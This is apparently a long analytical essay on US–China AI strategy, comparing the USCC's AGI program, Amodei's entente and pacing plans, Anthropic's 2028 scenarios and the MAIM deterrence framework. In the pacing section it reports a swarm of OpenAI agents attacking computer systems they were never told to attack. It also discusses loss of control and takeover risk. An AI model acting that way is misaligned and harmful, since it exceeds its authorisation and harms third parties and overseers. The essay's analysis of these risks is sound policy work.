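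When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken conceded that there were risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. Most Americans would probably agree, but he was assuming that the government that builds AGI will be able to control it, which is what Axios had asked about.

### From leadership to monopoly

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues described the recommendation in more alarming terms, as a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in which the government uses the Defense Production Act to send chips to a compound in the desert. They say its stated goal is a strategic monopoly.

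The Commission stated a different goal, "U.S. AGI leadership". It didn't mention a compound or claim that AGI would overcome China's nuclear deterrent, which a strategic monopoly would require. Leadership is much easier to achieve, so its odds must be higher. The deterrence paper's description makes the Commission's goal seem far more ambitious than it was.

The description is fair in other respects. DX ratings do rest on the Defense Production Act, and AGI as the Commission defines it would be close to superintelligence. Chinese planners might read the proposal much as Hendrycks and colleagues do, since the original Manhattan Project ended with the United States using its new weapon on two cities. Beijing's interpretation would affect whether it tried to stop the program, but it is not evidence of what the commissioners expected.

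### Whether a project could be secured

*America's Superintelligence Project*, the 2025 study by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, addresses the security problem that the Commission left out. It concludes that American AI data centers are vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage. One attack it describes would cost about $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data center for six months or more. Many critical components also come from China, which could tamper with them or delay replacements. A DX rating wouldn't prevent those delays, because it can't compel Chinese factories to fill American orders faster.

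The Harrises also doubted that companies could bring every existing site up to the necessary standard, so a serious project would have to design security in from the start. Using existing data centers would be faster, but the results would be easier to steal and the sites easier to disable. The Commission's two measures would mostly speed up development, so how much they would raise the odds of American dominance depends on security work that it didn't propose.

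Chinese developers can also gain capabilities from American models without stealing the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A better-funded American program might give Chinese developers better models to learn from, at least if the companies kept selling access to them.

### What Washington did

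There is no public sign that Congress set up the program in the two years after the Commission proposed it. In the defense authorization act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study the future of AI, including AGI, which is a much smaller step than a crash program to build it. By August 2026, Congress was also hearing about public ownership of AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) treats such stakes mainly as a way to share the wealth from AI.

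The Genesis Mission of November 2025 is closer to a national AI project. President Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train scientific models on it, and use AI agents for research. The mission's aim is faster scientific discovery, although the order compares it to the Manhattan Project. Private companies still build the most capable general models, and the mission doesn't put the government in charge of them.

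The Commission later shifted its emphasis. In USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the race with a deadline is in quantum computing, where the Commission wants America to be first by 2030. It says it "presumes" China is racing in that field and probably hiding its best work, an assumption it never spelled out for AGI in 2024. The list's AI measures include tracking technology for advanced chips and a rule letting customers in countries like China rent the best chips through the cloud but not buy them. One recommendation on advanced technology is classified, so the Commission may have said more about AGI in private.

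The 2026 report, released on November 18, made 30 recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the main proposals on AI were security reviews for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a requirement that chip exporters show their sales to China don't use up capacity that America needs. The summary mentions no AGI program. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission called China's shortfall in computing power "substantial" and attributed it largely to export controls. If that is right, the government already had a way to improve America's odds of being first by slowing China down.

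Two days earlier, the Commerce Department had gone further than the Commission's rental plan with a new rule to block Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff research paper from March, warned that even successful limits on computing for training might not stop China from building AI advantages through its factories and the data they generate. China could then lose the race to AGI and still be a formidable industrial rival.

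## The democratic entente: a coalition leads and others join

Amodei proposed the entente in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a month before the Commission asked Congress to race for AGI. Under his proposal, a group of countries would lead instead of one. Amodei finds AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate", so he wants democracies to set the terms for AI's arrival.

### From chips to a settlement

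The strategy has five steps, most of which Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, quotes at length:

1. The coalition secures the supply chain for powerful AI.
2. It scales up its own AI quickly.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. It uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy.

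As countries join, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Amodei hopes they will eventually decide they are better off giving up the contest in return for the benefits and not having to fight "a superior foe". An AGI race succeeds if America beats its rivals, but the entente can also succeed by persuading them to join. It therefore depends less on decisive power, because a rival might settle even if the coalition's advantage is too small to win a war.

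Aschenbrenner would make China an offer only once America was clearly about to win. Amodei's coalition would start sharing benefits earlier, with a growing number of countries, and would eventually give China the same terms as everyone else.

A rival will join only if it prefers joining to competing or attacking, so the conditions for joining matter as much as the size of the lead. Corr, who supports the strategy, thinks China would first have to stop its aggression toward Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would push through democratic reforms. He admits this may sound unlikely but thinks it is possible if democracies have a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

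Chinese leaders can read this too, and if they expect the deal to end with the Communist Party losing power, no amount of medicine or economic growth will persuade them to accept it. The coalition will then have to rely on coercion. A deal that only required China to stop competing would be easier to accept, but Amodei also wants members to support promoting democracy, and he doesn't say how far he would relax that demand to get China's agreement.

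Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The comparison also shows a risk, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water, although it had promised to use both peacefully. The "benefits" Amodei would share could mean new medicines, which carry little such risk, or the coalition's best models, which could arm a future rival.

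The word "entente" is French for an understanding, and the best-known one linked Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. In a footnote, Amodei credits the name to a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US government, which he says lays out roughly the same strategy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that other people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". His main objection is that nobody would control the resulting AI. A related 2024 Hoover Institution paper, co-written by Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, urged the United States to work with allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI and to plan for the whole coalition's defense, not just its own national security.

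### Amodei's hedges

Amodei calls the entente his "current guess" at the best approach and says it will be "very difficult to achieve". The coalition's advantage might be temporary, but he writes that if everything works, democracies "may be able to" turn their AI superiority into a lasting advantage. This could "optimistically" lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He expects AI to favor health by its nature, but sees "no strong reason to believe" that it will favor democracy and peace in the same way.

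None of these phrases converts to a number. The most pessimistic one, "perhaps not even likely", is about the triumph of liberal democracy and political stability. That triumph could fail to happen for many reasons besides China, including elections at home. Amodei could therefore think the coalition will probably lead in AI and still doubt that democracy will triumph.

He estimated elsewhere, in 2023, that AI had a 10 to 25 percent chance of destroying humanity, according to Corr. If that estimate still held, the entente could have at most a 75 to 90 percent chance of success, before counting anything China might do.

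### A coalition's lead and an American one

As long as the United States belongs to the coalition, an allied lead is at least as probable as an American one, because whenever America leads, the coalition does too:

P(allied lead) = P(US lead) + P(another member leads and the US does not)

The second term is probably small. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes a future in which democracies are far ahead, and even there every leading AI laboratory is in the United States.

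Allies make a bigger difference by helping America itself lead. The most advanced chips depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, machines from the Dutch company ASML, and memory, a market that South Korean companies lead. Washington can't keep this technology from China for long unless those governments cooperate. A coalition therefore raises the odds of both an American lead and an allied lead.

If the decisive AI sits in one country, though, the allies may share in the lead only in name. Japan or Britain could use an American system only with Washington's permission, which Washington could withdraw. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has a 60 percent chance of leading and another member has a 5 percent chance of leading in its place, so the chance of an allied lead is 65 percent. If there is only a 70 percent chance that a leading America would share control, the chance that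 the coalition as a whole gets a say over the decisive AI is at most 47 percent (70 percent of 60, plus 5), which is lower than the chance of an American lead.

Aschenbrenner never explained why China should trust the settlement's American promise of noninterference after an American victory. A coalition's promise would be more credible because several governments would have to agree to break it, but only if the other members could restrain Washington.

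Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has explored a way to give them that power. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest that a multilateral AGI project could copy Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system. Members' votes depended on how much they had invested. Comsat, the American member, started with about 61 percent, and its share fell as other countries invested more. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that both America and its allies did better this way than they would have if America had acted alone.

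Amodei would have private companies build AI while working closely with democratic governments. In a project like Intelsat, the member countries would instead own the project jointly, so allies would actually share in an American lead. The United States would have to give up more than it did in 1964, because American companies have already built the technology and would want to keep it. Giving more countries access to the project would also give spies more places to steal its secrets.

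Intelsat had mixed success in getting rivals to join. China joined in 1977, but the Soviet Union, the main rival at the time, stayed out for more than two decades. It helped set up a competing organization, Intersputnik, because it preferred a worse system of its own to a minority vote in Intelsat.

Coalitions are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He was describing a single government, and a dozen governments would probably take longer to agree on what to offer China.

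### One pole or two

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei published an essay on DeepSeek and export controls that put the forecast in terms of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides. Otherwise it would be unipolar, at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might take a long-lasting lead. He considered well-enforced export controls the most important factor in which would happen. A few months earlier, he had treated denying chips to rivals as one of five steps.

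Amodei also didn't expect a bipolar world to be balanced. Even at parity in AI, he wrote, it "seems likely" that China could direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses. Combined with its industrial base, this could give it a commanding lead in everything. If he is right, the coalition needs to be well ahead in AI to avoid falling behind overall. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that China is slower than America to put new technology to use, and notes that its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

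Anthropic continued to make the argument about chips in Senate testimony, where Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The word "controllable" is important because China's talent or energy supply might matter as much, but Congress can't do much about either.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Amodei writes that he believes "deeply in our ability to prevail". He means humanity's ability to get through those risks, so the statement is not a forecast about China. One of the risks is that someone uses AI to seize power, and his list of possible culprits includes democratic governments and AI companies as well as the Chinese Communist Party. The entente would give military superiority to democratic governments and AI companies, so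 its success depends on how they behave once they have it.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper gives the fullest version of the forecast. It describes two possible worlds in 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived.

| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| What policymakers do | Tighten chip controls, disrupt the copying of American models, speed up adoption | Fail to build on the lead, or loosen chip controls |
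| American lead in models | 12–24 months and growing | A few months |
| Use of AI at home | Strong growth across American industry | China adopts slightly weaker models faster |
| Markets abroad | Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centers spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Probability | None given | None given |

The copying in the table is mostly "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories distill American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The laboratories also use smuggled American chips and rent American chips in data centers outside China.

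The closest the paper comes to a probability is a "high likelihood" that people will look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity". Anthropic doesn't estimate how likely America is to take that opportunity, and writes only that it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The wording of the conditions is more informative. Scenario one "can be achieved" if policymakers act, while scenario two "happens" if they don't. Action therefore seems to be necessary for a long lead but not sufficient, which gives

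P(scenario one) = P(policymakers act) × P(long lead | they act)

If both probabilities were 70 percent, scenario one would have a 49 percent chance. Someone could agree with everything the paper says about export controls and still think the good outcome unlikely, only because they doubted that Washington would act.

The second scenario is also close to the present in model quality. The paper's introduction warns that Chinese companies could catch up "and even overtake" America, but in the scenario they are a few months behind. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead to be "at least several months". The scenario is worse for America mainly because China gains ground in adoption, hacking and foreign markets. The size of today's lead therefore isn't enough by itself to tell which of the two scenarios is coming.

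Many futures fit neither scenario, so a low probability for one doesn't imply a high probability for the other. For example, America might lead by eight months, or its models might be 18 months ahead while China leads in using AI in factories. Ding complains that Anthropic offers a false choice between its own policy and authoritarian rule. He also points out that American and Chinese AI are not separate, since Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use a Chinese model.

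Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 in one essay is compatible with Anthropic's forecast of 2028 in the next, because AI that arrives in 2027 will "have arrived" by 2028. ChinAI's further objection, which mocks the different dates, is therefore weak.

Scenario one keeps the idea that a lead attracts partners, who enlarge the market for American AI and strengthen the coalition, which then extends the lead. But it seeks a more modest settlement than Amodei did in 2024, when he wanted rivals to give up competing. The paper aims for "significant leverage" to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, and it predicts that the contest will continue indefinitely. This later version of the entente promises less, but it is more likely to succeed because cooperation on a few issues is much easier to get than a rival's agreement to stop competing.

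Ding thinks tighter chip controls could defeat even this aim, because they would make China less willing to cooperate on safety. He accepts that the controls might be worthwhile despite this drawback but wants Anthropic to acknowledge it. Anthropic argues that China will be more willing to talk if America is far ahead. Neither side has much evidence, because America has not yet had a lead of 12 to 24 months to use in negotiations.

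### A lead to spend

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to use part of the lead to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

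His plan also centers on a coalition. First, every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that others can check what it is doing. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Until the third step succeeds, the amount of slowing depends on the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of Chinese projects. Suppose the United States leads by *L* months and cuts its speed to a fraction *r* of what it was, while China continues at the speed that both had before. China draws level after

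*T* = *L* / (1 − *r*) months

In that time America makes *r* × *T* months' worth of progress, so it gains *T* − *rT* = *L* months for safety work. At half speed, for example, a six-month lead lasts a year and gives six extra months for safety work. Slowing down less makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase this gain.

Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of several months is too short for that. The 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's first scenario could be enough, but America would then have used up its whole lead and be level with China, which is the bipolar world that he thinks favors China. To gain a year for safety work and still be six months ahead, the United States would have to start with a lead of 18 months. The same lead would last longer if export controls held China back, which explains why Amodei also asked Washington in the September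 essay not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

The calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. But if Chinese developers stay close by copying American models, as Anthropic says, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, and the lead would provide more time than calculated.

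Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for Forethought, argues that Amodei focuses on America's lead in research when its lead in computing power matters more. America is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. It could therefore give up some of its research lead to work on safety, then match China's pace with a fraction of its own computing power. Parrack also doubts that slowing down would be much of a setback, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This makes pacing look more feasible, provided that the advantage in computing lasts and China doesn't steal the results.

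In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes a law that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Two 90-day waits in a year would use up a six-month lead if China didn't slow down. As Parekh notes in *AI* (2026), Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version on itself, which would use up far less of a lead.

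The politics were difficult at home and abroad. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September proposal as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Singer thinks China's position could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models. Leicht warns that if one major American developer refuses to slow down, almost as much risk remains. He also warns that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. In Washington, the Trump adviser David Sacks told the companies to "go ahead", since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission (Saunders, 2026, *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves*). His argument ignores the competition between American companies that worried Aschenbrenner. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate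 AI* that the November plan got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Who gains from the plan

Amodei runs a company that sells frontier AI and would benefit from his policies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. It was preparing to go public, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to an industry policing itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

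The conservative outlet The Daily Wire makes the same complaint about the 2028 paper, saying the paper uses real geopolitical risks to justify regulations that would cement Anthropic's dominance. That misdescribes the paper, which recommends closing loopholes in chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI, not a licensing rule that would keep out small American competitors. But all three recommendations would benefit Anthropic. Chip controls hold back cheaper Chinese rivals, a ban on distillation protects its main product, and export promotion would bring it customers.

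Amodei's theory of safety also gives him a reason to stay ahead. He argues that a careful company can pull its competitors toward better practices, and that this works better if it is in the lead. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

None of this makes the forecast wrong, and Anthropic has accepted some costs for its views. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China or other restricted regions, and Chhabra testified that no other frontier company had done so. But Anthropic's interest does make it a poor judge of how much export controls will achieve, which is the most important number missing from the 2028 paper. Jensen Huang, Anthropic's best-known opponent on China, is no more neutral, because he runs Nvidia and the controls stop it from selling its best chips to Chinese customers.

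## Mutual assured AI malfunction: a bid for monopoly will be stopped

Amodei's coalition would first win military superiority and then offer its rivals a settlement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the rivals would sabotage the bid for superiority before it succeeded. They advise the United States to give up on a monopoly and prepare for a standoff.

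### Why rivals would not wait

A country that builds superintelligence could turn it on its rivals if it keeps control, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Chinese leaders would therefore have a reason to stop an American project whether they thought the Americans were competent or reckless. The risk of losing control would give even friendly countries some reason to object.

The fear of a controlled superintelligence depends on a belief Aschenbrenner shares, that a country with sole possession of it could dominate all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare that country's position to that of the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner concludes that America must get there first because the prize is so large, but Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals won't let America have it because so much is at stake.

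The argument links two of the four steps to dominance. The more decisive rivals expect superintelligence to be, the more they will risk to stop the leader. Anyone who gives step four (the AI yields decisive power) higher odds should therefore usually give step two (rivals don't stop the project) lower odds. Rivals act on what they believe, so they might stop a project that would have brought much less power than they feared.

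Hendrycks also doubts that America would start far ahead. In the Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he said the contest had become much closer since the idea of a Manhattan Project first circulated, so neither country could count on a substantial lead. He thought the two countries were roughly tied in models and data, with China somewhat ahead in energy and the United States ahead in chips.

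Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples from the nuclear age of people who wanted to stop a rival before it got the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. These examples show that preventive attacks are tempting, but they are poor evidence that a threatened state will act, because America attacked neither country and both got the bomb.

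### Two tiers of advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses "superweapon" to mean a breakthrough that gives one country a decisive edge. A superweapon could bring either of two tiers of advantage.

Subnuclear dominance, which leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents working, might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or from a new generation of drones.

A strategic monopoly requires overcoming those deterrents as well. AI might locate every mobile missile launcher, or make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide. It might also design a missile defense that stops whatever the other side has left. This is much harder to achieve, since a rival needs only a few surviving warheads to threaten several American cities.

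Hendrycks and colleagues write that superintelligence "could" bring a monopoly, a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's, who thinks it likely that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent. The weaker claim is enough for their plan because rivals only have to fear that America will gain that power, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan needs America to actually gain it.

How far a rival would go depends on the tier of dominance it expects. A rival that expects an American monopoly has a strong reason to act early, while its nuclear weapons can still deter the United States from retaliating. If it expects only subnuclear dominance, it would keep its deterrent and might accept being weaker. The broader claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI is harder to believe, because China has already put up with a large disadvantage in computing power.

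### How rivals would stop a project

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder:

1. spying on the project
2. covert sabotage that slows it or spoils its results
3. open cyberattacks
4. physical strikes on data centers or their power supply
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would probably not need to resort to physical strikes. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment program.

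*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that a project to build superintelligence could not protect itself. Satellites would spot a data center big enough for the job. Burying it would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and would push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A buried data center would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could sabotage it during the years of construction.

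One determined rival is enough to stop a bid for monopoly. If China and Russia each had a 50 percent chance of sabotaging an American project, and decided independently, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 75 percent. Hendrycks and Schmidt point out in their Time op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first. Russia therefore has little to gain from the race and a good reason to sabotage it.

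The prediction is more confident in some versions than in others. In the paper, states "will act to disable" threatening projects, which sounds close to certain. In the op-ed, rivals "might turn to threatening sabotage". In *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, rivals "would likely threaten or employ preventive sabotage". On the intelligence agencies' scale, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, but the newsletter's prediction covers threats as well as attacks, so the chance of an actual attack would be lower.

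The threat of sabotage alone can still prevent a project by persuading a government not to start it. If deterrence works perfectly, no sabotage occurs, so the absence of attacks so far could mean that the threat is working, but it could also mean that no rival has thought of making it.

### The outcome tree

The tree of outcomes that Hendrycks and colleagues draw for an American superintelligence project has six endings.

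| Does China sabotage the project? | Who is ahead? | Does the leader keep control? | Does it get a superweapon? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | – | Escalation |
| No | China | Yes | – | China crushes the US |
| No | China | No | – | Omnicide |
| No | US | Yes | Yes | The US crushes China |
| No | US | Yes | No | Escalation |
| No | US | No | – | Omnicide |

American dominance is only one of the six outcomes, but the tree has no probabilities, so this doesn't imply a one-in-six chance. In the fifth row, which is the least obvious, America outpaces China and controls its own AI but fails to get superintelligence or a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing still treats the bid for monopoly as a severe escalation.

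The wording gives some idea of the odds. The caption calls extreme escalation the "typical outcome", and the section on intelligence recursion calls loss of control "highly likely". Suppose "typical" means that escalation is the most common ending, and "highly likely" means at least 80 percent and applies to every project that escapes sabotage. To give America its best chance, suppose also that it always outpaces China and always gets a superweapon if it keeps control. Escalation then comes only from sabotage, which has probability *s*, and it must be at least as common as omnicide:

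*s* ≥ 0.8 × (1 − *s*), so *s* ≥ 0.44

At most 56 percent of projects would escape sabotage, and America would keep control in at most a fifth of those, so its chance of dominance would be at most 11 percent.

The chance of American dominance depends heavily on the chance of losing control. A project that advanced more slowly, with people checking each step, might have only a 20 percent chance of losing control. Dominance could then have up to a 44 percent chance with escalation still the most likely ending. If the chance of losing control were 80 percent, dominance would have at most a 20 percent chance even if no rival interfered. Someone who accepts that loss of control is "highly likely" therefore has sufficient reason to reject the project without the sabotage argument, which gets most of the attention.

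Hendrycks gave one estimate of his own, telling Frazier that the chance of AI ending in catastrophe, or extremely badly for everyone, was about 50 percent, down from 80 percent some years before. The estimate covers every way that AI might develop, including futures in which nobody starts a national project, so it can't be used as a probability in the tree. It does show that he objects to racing without being certain of disaster.

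In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi calls the tree too pessimistic, because it is far from obvious that China would take superintelligence seriously enough in advance to risk a war over it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the argument into three claims, which makes it easier to see where a reader might disagree.

### A description and a recommendation

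The name MAIM covers two different claims, as thezvi points out, and a reader can accept either without the other. The first is that a crude form of the standoff exists by default. The second is that governments should deliberately make it more stable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about when MAIM becomes the default. The abstract says MAIM "already describes the strategic picture", while the executive summary says only that the world is approaching it. In Time the same week, Hendrycks and Schmidt expected that it "will become" the default as countries woke up to the possibility. Two weeks later, Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and didn't think the idea was yet on China's radar.

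The later versions are easier to defend. Rivals may already be able to sabotage American AI projects, but a threat deters only people who know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, writing that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. This affects the odds of American dominance because a project that started before China was paying attention might escape sabotage. The chance that China stops an American project should therefore rise as officials in Beijing come to believe in superintelligence.

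"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends ways to keep sabotage from leading to war. Governments should explain the steps on the escalation ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They should get better at disrupting AI projects without physical strikes, and put large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Inspections would help them distinguish data centers used to pursue superintelligence from those that run ordinary consumer services. AI systems might eventually do some of the inspecting, since they could report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

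Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to stay vulnerable by reaching understandings against fortifying data centers. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their missile defenses because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. This advice is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's lockdown. Hendrycks told Frazier that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, make American companies less competitive and leave the standoff less stable.

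The paper recommends protecting model weights, but mainly from terrorists and other rogue actors. A laboratory would have to be secure enough to keep out a terrorist group and open enough for Chinese intelligence to see its work. That is possible in principle, since states have far better spies than terrorists do. But if Chinese spies can watch a project closely enough to know when to sabotage it, they can probably also steal a good deal from it. An American lead in algorithms would not last long under those conditions.

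The name MAIM is modeled on mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival succeeded instead of retaliating afterwards. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the state would therefore have to judge when a project had become too dangerous, whereas MAD has a clear red line in a nuclear attack.

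If Washington adopted the policy, it would also threaten Chinese projects. The op-ed in Time urges the United States to make clear that any rival's bid for superintelligence will provoke retaliation. The strategy is meant to lower the odds of both Chinese and American dominance. An American official might consider this worthwhile even if the United States were the favorite in an open race, because losing could be much worse than not racing.

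### Competing without a monopoly

MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The others are nonproliferation, which includes tighter export controls on AI chips, and competitiveness, which includes making more of those chips in the United States. Both could preserve an American lead, which looks odd alongside the advice that America not seek dominance.

The stated purpose of the export controls is to keep chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will cooperate. But they also criticize people who would sell chips to anyone who can pay, "including adversaries". They say they want the Western world to remain "at the forefront", and in Time Hendrycks and Schmidt describe MAIM itself as designed to "maintain strategic advantage". In an announcement from a sister organization of the Center for AI Safety, a supporter recommends the strategy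 as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership".

The case for domestic chipmaking is more openly about China. Hendrycks told Frazier that companies in the West and allied countries add more than 90 percent of the value in AI chips, but that the supply chain ends in Taiwan. He cited forecasters who put the chance of a Chinese invasion this decade at 20 percent or more. An invasion or blockade, he said, would wipe out America's advantage in computing.

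They reconcile all this with a balance of power by separating ordinary competition from a bid for monopoly. Countries would compete in chips, robots and drones but hold back from intelligence recursion, the fully autonomous AI research that might lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks compares this to the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals but neither still sought a nuclear monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the sabotage threat is meant to maintain "some balance of power", which leaves room for one side to be stronger.

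Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. If deterrence limits how capable the AI can become, the number of chips matters more. A country with three times as many chips could run roughly three times as many AI workers of the same quality. America could then be much richer than China and still be unable to overcome China's nuclear deterrent.

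So the strategy is consistent as long as both sides can tell a large lead from a bid for monopoly, which is difficult because the same chips serve both purposes. America has about nine times China's AI computing power, according to the Forethought study by Parrack. If computing power alone set the pace, a recursion that took China 18 months would take America two months. China would have much less time to notice the project and stop it, so it might strike earlier or on weaker evidence. Export controls that widened the gap would increase that risk unless inspections improved too.

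Domestic chipmaking also removes a vulnerability that helps maintain the standoff. While America depends on Taiwan for chips, China can threaten the American AI industry by threatening the island. Moving production to Arizona would weaken that threat, much as fortifying a data center would make sabotage less of a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues support the factories even though they oppose fortifying data centers. They could answer that American data centers would stay exposed wherever the chips came from, and that leaving the whole supply within China's reach would be reckless. Both points are reasonable, but Beijing would still see America becoming harder to stop.

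The standoff isn't supposed to be permanent either. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off destabilizing projects "for some years" while states develop better ways to verify what others are doing, though *Against racing to AGI (2025)* interprets MAIM as a world in which nobody builds superintelligence and both sides slow down. Hendrycks told Frazier that countries might eventually allow a project that was more multilateral or clearly shared its benefits. Such a project would not bring American dominance. If the standoff collapsed first, though, the country with the most chips would start the race with an advantage, and the strategy's other two parts are meant to ensure that country is the United States.

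## How large the American lead is and whether it can last

In late 2024 the Commission judged that America was ahead in AI models, and a few months later Hendrycks thought the two countries were roughly tied. There is no single American lead, because a country can be months ahead in the models it sells, years ahead in chips and behind in electricity. The four proposals depend on different leads.

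| Kind of lead | Position in late 2026 | Which proposal relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | US ahead, by about three to nine months on most estimates | None directly, though this is what most people measure |
| Unreleased models and algorithms | US probably ahead, by an unknown amount | Aschenbrenner's |
| Computing power | US has seven to nine times as much | The Commission's and Amodei's |
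| Chip production | US and its allies far ahead | Amodei's, and the competitiveness part of the deterrence strategy |
| Electricity | China ahead | None; Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both count it in China's favor |
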